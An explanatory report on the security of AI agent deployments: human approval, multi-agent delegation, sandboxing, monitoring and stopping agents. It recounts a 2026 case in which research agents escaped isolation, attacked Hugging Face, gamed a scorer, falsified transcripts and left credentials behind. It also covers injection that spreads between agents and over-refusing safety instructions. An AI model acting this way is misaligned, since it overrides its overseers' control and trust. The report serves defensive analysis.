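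The user could write the limits they foresee into their original instructions, where they would apply every time without anyone's attention. This doesn't help with cases nobody foresaw, which is where a person's judgement is most useful, provided that the approval request shows whose files the agent wants to delete.

Critics of routine approval argue that it gives false assurance. In Anthropic's experiment, about six out of seven dangerous commands would have gone ahead with a person's approval on record. A manager who saw that record might conclude that somebody had checked each action, and so grant the agent wider access. Attackers could make matters worse by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in the Singapore Consensus.

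This evidence concerns frequent, badly explained requests, and a person who gets three clear ones a day might do better. But asking less often may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. Yan's participants, who saw plain descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount involved, blocked about 60%. The people and tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but together with Wu and colleagues' results, this gap suggests that a company should improve what its reviewers see as well as ask them less often.

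A company can also measure how well its own reviewers do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. It also recommends rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who understand the work and have nothing to gain from approving it. These measures take staff time, which is easier to justify for 20 requests a day than for 400. If reviewers approve most of the planted errors, the company should stop counting their approval as a limit on the damage the agent can do.

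## Letting agents give work and information to one another

An approval request shows a reviewer the action that one agent proposes to take. If that agent is acting on something another agent sent it, the reviewer also needs to know where the information came from, and the harness may have no record of that. Deployers who connect agents therefore have to decide which agents may give each other work, what they may pass on, and how much authority goes with it.

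### How people connect agents

The simplest reason to use several agents is speed. The Bun port took only 11 days partly because up to 64 agents worked at once. Another reason is specialisation. An agent that only searches contracts needs few tools and can have much narrower credentials than one that does everything. In other cases the agents belong to different firms. A company's purchasing agent may have to ask a supplier's agent for a quote because it has no access to the supplier's stock records.

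In many teams, a coordinating agent splits up the job, sends each part to a helper and combines the results. In others, the agents are peers that message one another until they agree on an answer. Helpers can also work without contacting one another while ordinary software combines their results. Any of these teams may share a memory, so that the notes one agent saves are later read by the others.

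Agents built by different people need a common format for exchanging work and information. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a standard way to find and call tools. Agent-to-agent protocols give them a standard way to find other agents, send them tasks and get files back. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu et al., 2026) shows that these protocols also create new weaknesses, some in how agents find each other and some in the rules of the exchange.

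An agent that uses a common format may still be dishonest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can publish tools or agents under names that resemble legitimate ones. They add that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which dishonest publishers can easily exploit.

### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and task type. The teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team did relative to one agent, averaged across models. For example, +81% means the finance score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

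| Type of task | One agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The finance tasks are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

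Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve about 45% of the tasks alone, though the office tasks were an exception. If that pattern holds, teams will be worthwhile for fewer of today's jobs as models improve, but people will also give those models harder jobs.

These teams had at most four agents and used models that are now old, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues also measured success within a fixed budget rather than speed, which was the main attraction for Bun. But using a team for speed costs more money, because the teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, to match a single agent's performance.

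*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines larger teams in web development. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that, while total use kept rising as the team grew. A low token count doesn't show that the resulting website was good.

### Errors that later agents accept as fact

When an agent passes on a conclusion, it often leaves out the evidence. A purchasing agent might receive "this supplier is certified" with no sign that the agent that wrote it was guessing.

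Kim and colleagues estimated that errors were amplified by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose helpers had no contact, and by 4.4 in teams with a coordinator that checked results. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, based on records of each run. Measured by failed tasks, the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Teams that check results did better on both measures, but a deployer shouldn't expect a coordinator to remove three quarters of the mistakes.

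Unlike those benchmark tests, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied a working system of six OpenClaw agents with real email accounts, chat channels, file storage and the ability to run commands. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents had few restrictions and could even rewrite their own instructions, so a careful company's agents should do better. The study shows that certain failures can happen, but it wasn't designed to measure how often.

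In one case, an agent named Ash reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but its owner checked the mailbox and found the email still there. Another agent that received Ash's report would probably have accepted it and carried on.

A second agent doesn't always provide an independent check. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly disbelieved the email, and one praised the other's refusal as "good redundancy". But both had confirmed the owner's identity by asking the chat account that the impostor had supposedly taken over, so if the story had been true, both would have been wrong. They also ran on the same model, which makes them more likely to make the same mistake.

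### Instructions that spread

In most companies, only a few agents read material from outside. An attacker who gets a planted instruction past one of them may be able to use that agent to reach the company's other agents, including agents with more access. The instruction then comes from another of the company's agents, so the receiving agent has more reason to trust it.

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents started work, one received a malicious message intended to make the lab's robot cause an explosion. The first recipient was never the lab manager or the agent that programmed the robot, so the message normally had to spread to other agents to do harm. Without defences, 42 of 180 simulations ended in an explosion. The agents reworded the message as they passed it on, so a filter looking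 for the original wording would have missed many copies.

The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones resist better. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) simulated a team of six coding agents, one of which started with an idea and an urge to spread it. The researchers had refined the wording over many rounds to maximize its spread. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

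Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that were supposed to be writing software started discussing whale welfare and set up a project to preserve whale sounds. The idea wasn't dangerous, but a company paying for the software would have lost the work. Ideas of both kinds spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

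Shared memory can spread planted text without any agent sending a message. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a simulation of 20 agents using a shared store of about 200 entries, five of them planted. With no defence, half the agents had been exposed after five steps and all by the end. A strict check on new entries stopped the spread. A looser check let four of the five planted entries through, and the spread was as fast as with no check. The speed depends partly on the simulation's assumption that agents save what they retrieve 30% of the time. An exposed agent also won't necessarily follow the planted text.

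In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent named Ash adopted group rules from a document that an outsider could still edit. Ash later followed harmful additions to the rules, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the chat server. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. A copy of the rules that only the owner could change would have prevented the later additions.

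In a separate test, an agent refused every attempt to make it broadcast malicious instructions to other agents. The outcomes may have differed because the refused messages looked like attacks, while Ash's document looked like the group's own rules.

Agents can also warn each other. Doug noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to it and to Mira, which had been complying. Doug told Mira, which then became more cautious. A deployer who stops agents from talking to each other would lose this benefit too.

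### How a weak tool borrows a trusted agent's powers

An attacker doesn't need to spread anything from one agent to another if one agent already has enough authority. In the procurement scenario described earlier, from the May 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker uses a minor tool to change contracts and approve payments.

Suppose the tool only converts suppliers' quotes into a standard format and has no permission to pay anyone. But the procurement agent acts on the tool's output and can approve payments. If the attacker uses the tool to get the agent to approve a payment, the payment system checks the agent's credentials and finds them valid.

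The log then shows that the procurement agent approved a payment to a supplier. The entry is accurate and looks like hundreds of others. Software that watches for unusual behaviour may not flag it, because this agent normally approves payments. The log doesn't give the reason for the payment. If each entry also recorded who had asked for the purchase and which agents and tools had handled the request, an auditor could find payments that no employee had requested. A payment system that required this record before releasing the money could stop them.

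The scenario is invented, but Shapira and colleagues found a similar weakness in a working agent called Ash. A researcher changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash checked the researcher's permanent user number and refused to obey. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and settings files, and gave the researcher administrative access. The impersonator was a person, but another agent could fool an agent that trusts display names in the same way. Checking the permanent number in every channel would have prevented the attack on that platform. Verifying identity is harder when agents deal with each other across many platforms.

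### Loops that use up resources

Agents that can give each other work can also keep each other working indefinitely. Shapira and colleagues told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages with a follow-up question. Their conversation lasted at least nine days, and during it they started designing a system for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for.

The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words, which costs very little. It would have cost more if each reply had involved a long search or creating more agents. In a related test, Ash was asked to monitor a file, started two background programs with no stopping point, and then reported that the setup was complete. The owner could have kept paying for these programs without seeing any conversation.

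People can also mistake an exchange that a person is prompting for a runaway loop between agents. Before the planned test, an owner shut Flux down to end what looked like such a loop, and later found that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

A delegation loop can lead to the other failures. In the agencies' scenario, agents keep delegating until the system is overloaded, and one of them eventually picks a malicious tool. The tool returns instructions that compromise a neighbouring agent and give the attacker access to sensitive data. A limit on delegation might have prevented all of this, even though it wouldn't detect malicious tools.

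### What the safeguards cost

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys. Agents should prove who they are in each exchange, and the system should refuse any agent that isn't on a trusted list. Logs would then show which agent did what, which isn't possible if several agents share a key. The checks take little time, but somebody has to maintain the list, and a supplier's new agent can't do business until it has been added. Identities would not have stopped the theft in the procurement scenario, because the procurement agent really was making the payments.

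Reducing authority at each handover would help more there. For example, a coordinator allowed to spend up to $5,000 on office chairs could let a helper read three suppliers' price lists for one hour but not buy anything. An attacker who took over the helper could still report a false price, but could not place an order. The agencies also recommend recording each grant of authority and preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

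As with any task-scoped access, someone has to predict what each part of the job needs. If the helper finds that a fourth supplier is best, it has to go back to the coordinator, which may have to ask a person. In a long chain, a small request could pass through several agents before reaching one that can grant it.

Limits on delegation are less of a burden. A deployer can cap the number of messages, the number of helpers, the length of the chain or the total spending. A cap of 50 messages would have ended Ash and Flux's conversation early. A limit has almost no effect on a legitimate job until the job reaches it, and then a person has to decide whether to let the job continue.

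Checking what agents tell each other is harder. Peigné and colleagues compared two ways of making agents more suspicious, which were adding safety instructions and giving each agent a false memory of having safely handled a malicious request. They call the second a vaccine. Each method had a passive version, which only encouraged agents to refuse malicious instructions, and an active version, which also encouraged them to stop the instructions from spreading. They measured cooperation by how often agents followed unusual but harmless requests.

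| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the agents much less cooperative. One version of GPT-4o had no explosions with active instructions, but it followed only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. With GPT-3.5, the same instructions made explosions more common. The vaccines had no measurable effect on cooperation, so not every defence imposes the "tax" in the paper's title.

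The cooperation test covered only odd requests, so a team with safety instructions might still do its everyday work well. It might also fail at unusual jobs, which are often the reason companies want agents. Even with the active vaccine, 18 of 180 simulations ended in an explosion, which would be far too many in a real lab.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made newer models almost immune to them. Such a warning is easy to add, but deployers who use one should check whether their agents have also started refusing reasonable requests from each other.

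Separate software can inspect agents' messages. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes monitors that block leaks in conversations between agents, and a system that records exchanges and can revoke an agent's access. According to the survey, doing this for large numbers of agents without slowing their work too much is an open problem.

The agencies also suggest that several agents approve moderately risky actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The case of Doug and Mira shows that a vote among agents may be worth little. The vote would be more reliable if the agents used different models and checked different sources, but that would also take longer and cost more.

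### New risks, or old ones in longer chains

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) defines its field as covering threats that "emerge or are amplified through agent interactions". Known remedies may be enough for threats that are only amplified, so the distinction matters to deployers.

Loops and borrowed authority are both old problems. Two automatic out-of-office replies can answer each other endlessly, and email software has long had ways to prevent this. In the 1980s, programmers described the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority on another's behalf. The safeguards against both problems are mostly a matter of engineering, and Shapira and colleagues' agents lacked many of them.

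Errors also accumulate in any long chain. If each handover has a 2% chance of adding a mistake that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such mistake after ten handovers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The same calculation applies to handovers between employees. However, employees usually differ more in what they know than copies of the same model do, so adding another agent to check the work may help less than adding another person.

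Planted instructions resemble computer worms, which also spread by making each infected machine contact others. A worm normally exploits a particular flaw, which an update can fix. The wording of a plain-language instruction can change at every step, and the receiving agent has to judge whether the instruction is legitimate. Separating agents and limiting their permissions still help, as similar measures do against worms, but there is no equivalent of the update.

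*Architecture matters for multi agent security* provides the strongest evidence that a team's risk depends on more than the risks of its individual members. It tested teams built to attempt harmful tasks, varying the agents' roles, connections and memory across six models. The same model could refuse a task in one arrangement and carry it out in another, and the safest pattern of connections in one setting was the riskiest in another. These experiments concern harmful requests, and hijacked teams might behave differently, but they give a deployer good reason to test the whole team rather than only testing each agent separately.

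Few published tests do this. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing security tests mostly cover single agents, and *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes research on the risks of agents interacting as "largely exploratory". A company that connects its agents will therefore have to do much of the testing itself, and repeat it when someone changes an agent's role or connects it to another agent.

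## Isolating agents, watching them and stopping them

A company can choose which of its agents to connect, but agents sometimes connect in ways nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents separately when they made contact with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put each agent in a sandbox and limited its network access, but the agents got past this isolation. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the intrusion, but nobody stopped the test.

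### What each protection does

A sandbox keeps a deleted folder or a crashed program from affecting the rest of the machine, while network limits control which other machines the agent's code can contact. A deployer needs both, because an agent in a perfect sandbox could still send a customer list to a stranger if it had network access. Monitoring records what an agent does and alerts someone when something looks wrong, but it prevents harm only if a person or a program acts in time.

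An agent with no connections would be easy to contain, but it couldn't do much. Coding agents, for instance, often need packages, which are ready-made software that other people publish online. Letting an agent fetch them directly from the internet also gives it a way to send information out. One compromise is an internal package service, which downloads the packages the agent requests, keeps copies and passes them on. The agent then has no internet connection of its own, but it can communicate with a machine that has one.

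OpenAI used this arrangement in its research environment. The agents got their packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines, and some could also read web pages through a separate, centrally controlled service. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that these controls "balanced security and utility" given its understanding of the threat at the time.

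### Notes in the package service

The trouble began during training, when agents received tasks they had no proper way to finish. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent tried to get the files through Artifactory, a package service, but failed and left a stray file there. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

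OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential so that they could install packages, and the agents used it to leave notes for one another. They didn't need a security flaw to do this, but by May 26 some had found one that let them reach the internet through the service, partly with the help of the notes. An internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time. But the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the notes or grasp their significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

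On June 26, agents used the shared credential and another flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

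This was probably the best chance to prevent what followed. The tool worked, and the responders understood much of what it showed. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test going normally. A monitor is hard to use when permitted work resembles dangerous behavior, unless someone has decided beforehand which actions must end the run regardless of its purpose.

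The agents kept their access for another week. Late on July 4, their heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. Responders restoring it found an account and add-on programs that the agents had set up. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight GMT on July 8 and had a new message board later that day.

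### The intrusion

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started used the new board between July 8 and 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were stuck on their tasks, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material about the test.

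On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that someone had left in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. The next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's live servers reveal some of its own credentials. By the afternoon, agents could run commands there. They got from one such server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

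By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reports that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models and datasets it publishes. The damage was narrow compared with the access, and this seems to be mostly because of what the agents were looking for.

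The attack also affected a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of another, unnamed service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents used the Modal customer's application as a base for the attack, but Modal's own platform remained secure.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, an alert at OpenAI led staff to agents that were now attacking its research infrastructure. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. From this exchange, the companies began to realise on July 20 that they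 were investigating the same incident.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, though some of the unsolved tasks may just be very hard.

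An agent with an impossible task can stop and report the problem, but these agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had trained the main model, a research model it never intended to release, to be persistent. The company also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to find the limit of their abilities. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to explore their surroundings and find the board. Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of exploration. In one earlier task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

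Persistence is also why people want agents for difficult work. A deployer can limit how long an agent may spend on a task. This doesn't affect easy tasks, but the agent will fail some hard ones that it would have completed with more time. Giving an agent credit for reporting that a task is broken would sacrifice fewer successes, provided the agent doesn't learn to quit early. OpenAI has started to train its models this way.

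The agents then shared each discovery with one another. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an approved tool, and it thinks they generalised from this to improvised channels. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, and paused. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation, although the second had no authority to give it. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR found that of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack.

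Investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. The company inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that count as correct answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

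METR's explanation is probably better, because Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions. But METR's investigation also had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI to read them. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. The investigators write that they were conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions. Their remit didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the report doesn't assess the decision to let the test continue in June.

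### Which conveniences mattered

A shared credential let OpenAI set up package access once for many workloads. The same credential also let agents in separate sandboxes write to the same place, and gave them the starting point for becoming administrators.

Removing the shared credential in July did not stop the messages. METR explains that the agents could set up the second board with only the access they needed to install packages, because Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. The shared service therefore mattered more than the shared credential. Sharing one store of packages saves storage and avoids repeated downloads. A deployer could instead give each sandbox its own read-only copy of an approved collection, but someone would have to maintain the collection, and agents would get stuck whenever a package they needed was missing.

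The security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic failure of isolation. Every agent could reach one shared component that had network access, and unlike the makers of web browsers, OpenAI had not planned for the sandbox to fail. OpenAI stresses that the agents used flaws nobody had known about. That is a fair defence for most software, but a weaker one for a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI now argues that no single control should be "assumed to be fully robust".

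Narrow permissions limited the agents in some cases. One agent obtained a temporary credential from a Hugging Face server and tried to use it to list other parts of the system and read their secrets. The credential covered only that server and what ran on it, so the system denied its requests. Elsewhere, agents found credentials with much broader access.

### A test with the safeguards removed

For this test, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards that its customers' agents have. It switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents also lacked the usual standing instructions and the automated reviewer that checks risky actions. These conditions are very different from those at an ordinary company that installs a coding agent.

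After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products could cut this tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer on some of the recorded attacks and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

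The finding is reassuring for ordinary deployments, but it only describes what "could" happen, and OpenAI has not reported the same drop for every model or task. A hundredfold reduction from 700 attacking agents would still leave seven. They would have far less help from one another, but on July 11 just one or two agents found a technique that hundreds of others then used.

Agents have also crossed boundaries in ordinary work. In a July 20 post about a persistent model its staff used internally, OpenAI described an agent that noticed a resource was missing and began exploring other machines. Some belonged to other employees, but the agent failed to get into those. OpenAI had paused access to the model and added monitoring. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions it missed, including the exploration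 of other machines, to be of low severity.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), but it had not used them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because while investigating the incident OpenAI made its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. An alert alone also wouldn't have been enough, as the response on June 27 had shown.

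Monitoring also depends on an accurate record. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so that the record showed a different command from the one that had run. These were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though METR adds that the preparations for each falsified entry were visible in the transcript. A deployer can reduce the risk by having the systems an agent contacts keep their own logs, where the agent can't change them. Hugging Face matched its platform's logs with those it recovered from the agents' outside base.

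### When safety filters block the investigators

Hugging Face also had trouble with safeguards that were working as intended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The requests included large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

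The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With it, they worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days they would normally have expected. Running the model on their own machines also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. That requires suitable hardware, or a supplier the company trusts with the data, and someone to keep the setup current.

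In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security. The attacking agents weren't restricted by such filters, but the people investigating them were. Still, filters that let any self-described investigator through would also let attackers through, and Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

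Providers could instead verify security teams in advance and give them fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, calls for "putting advanced AI into defenders' hands". A company that applies for such access during an intrusion may get it too late, so it would still need its own model or a prior arrangement.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

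Fortune (2026) called the episode, in which agents broke into another company without orders, a "rogue AI incident". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while finding out what it could do. OpenAI describes the behaviour as misaligned and calls the incident a "warning shot", but says the agents were only trying to solve the test.

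The word "rogue" fits the agents in the sense that they acted outside what anyone had authorised. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on. The word fits less well if it means that they had turned against people or had an aim unrelated to their work, because they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group, but the group's projects were still mostly about the scorer.

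Calling the agents rogue can also draw attention away from the people who ran them. Horatau regards the incident as mainly a failure of security operations. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet in 1988. A reader of his blog replied that prosecutors would find it hard to prove intent, since this looked more like recklessness. That distinction may not protect a deployer from liability, and it wouldn't lessen the harm to a company whose systems an agent had entered.

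Fortune (2026) reported in August that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together. His company hosts spaces where people's agents can collaborate through a shared message board. OpenAI agrees that communication between agents isn't a problem in itself. In this case, agents with separate tasks exchanged credentials through a channel nobody had approved. A company can forbid and monitor such exchanges while still letting its agents cooperate on planned work.

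### What the response cost

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on July 20 and initially cut off all outbound network access from the affected research environment. By July 23, it had reported that every workload using the main research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version that was still running. Even the model's developer had trouble listing every copy in use. A company that lets each department install its own agents could easily have the same problem and be unable to stop the agents it had missed.

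OpenAI also delayed training. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The Hugging Face incident only partly explains these delays, because OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical hacking abilities.

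OpenAI puts the computing cost of its expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the cost of the model use it monitors, although this varies a lot. If a company spent $50,000 a month running agents and paid the same proportion, monitoring would add about $10,000. It could spend less by fully monitoring only the agents with access to sensitive systems. OpenAI's system runs a check that uses little computing on everything, and runs more intensive checks only when something looks suspicious.

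Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. The June run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but now it would stop unless someone could show that it was safe. This will interrupt some legitimate work. A research run would be delayed, but a company whose agent answers emergency calls would need another way to keep the service going before adopting the same rule.

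The improvements did not prevent another escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating all of its most capable models. It has since resumed, but frontier training no longer has live internet access.

OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Companies can fix known weaknesses, but the results suggest that they should keep testing a sandbox after it has passed once. Agents that work offline rely on material saved from the web, which goes out of date and can't respond to them as a live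 service would. An agent that handles current orders or security alerts couldn't work offline at all.

At OpenAI, work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Japanese news site also reports that the company can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

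That is fast compared with the attack on Hugging Face. The 17,600 actions that the company reconstructed took place over about four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, so agents working at that pace would take one or two more actions before the halt. But the 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive and another 30 to assess, the agents have time for about 160 actions. A fast halt can limit an attack that takes hours, but not a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

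### Why stopping an agent does not revoke its access

Stopping an agent means the model stops producing output or the harness stops carrying out its tool calls. This doesn't disable the agent's credentials, because the systems that accept them don't check whether the agent is still running, and anyone with a copy can keep using them. Programs the agent started can also keep running without the model.

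| Measure | What it ends | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the model | The agent's decisions | Programs it started and credentials it copied |
| Closing the sandbox's network connections | Contact between the sandbox and other machines | Programs already running elsewhere |
| Revoking credentials | Access through those credentials | The agent, which may look for other ways in |
| Rebuilding affected machines | Programs and accounts left on them | Copies of credentials stored elsewhere |

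In its July 5 response, OpenAI cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the route they had used. When the tests restarted, agents with the same sort of impossible tasks looked for another route and soon found one.

Two weeks later, on July 19, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, including a key for creating valid credentials. They used the key to make themselves administrators again. Neither halting the earlier agents nor cancelling every credential they had made would have prevented this, because the key they left behind could still create new ones. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the research environment.

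Agents had also left behind other things that switching off the models would not have removed. Earlier in July, some had obtained access tokens valid for a year. METR also found that agents had set up small programs to send information to the message board after their own runs had ended. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the models had used for messages.

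A company also can't revoke credentials for another company's systems. OpenAI could stop its agents, but it needed Hugging Face to cancel the credentials for Hugging Face's systems. A deployer whose agent works with suppliers or customers therefore needs to know whom to call at each of them, including at weekends. The agents' main advance through Hugging Face's systems happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

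Revoking a credential can interrupt legitimate work, especially when agents share it. If 50 agents use the same credential, revoking it to stop one also stops the other 49, so staff may hesitate while the damage continues. If each agent has its own credential, staff can cut off a suspicious agent immediately and restore its access later if the alarm was false.

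## Weighing the security costs against the gains

Most safeguards, such as giving every agent its own credential, take staff time, and a company has to decide how much of that time is worth spending. Security agencies, AI developers and working engineers give quite different answers, partly because they make different assumptions about how likely an incident is, how much it would cost, and who would pay.

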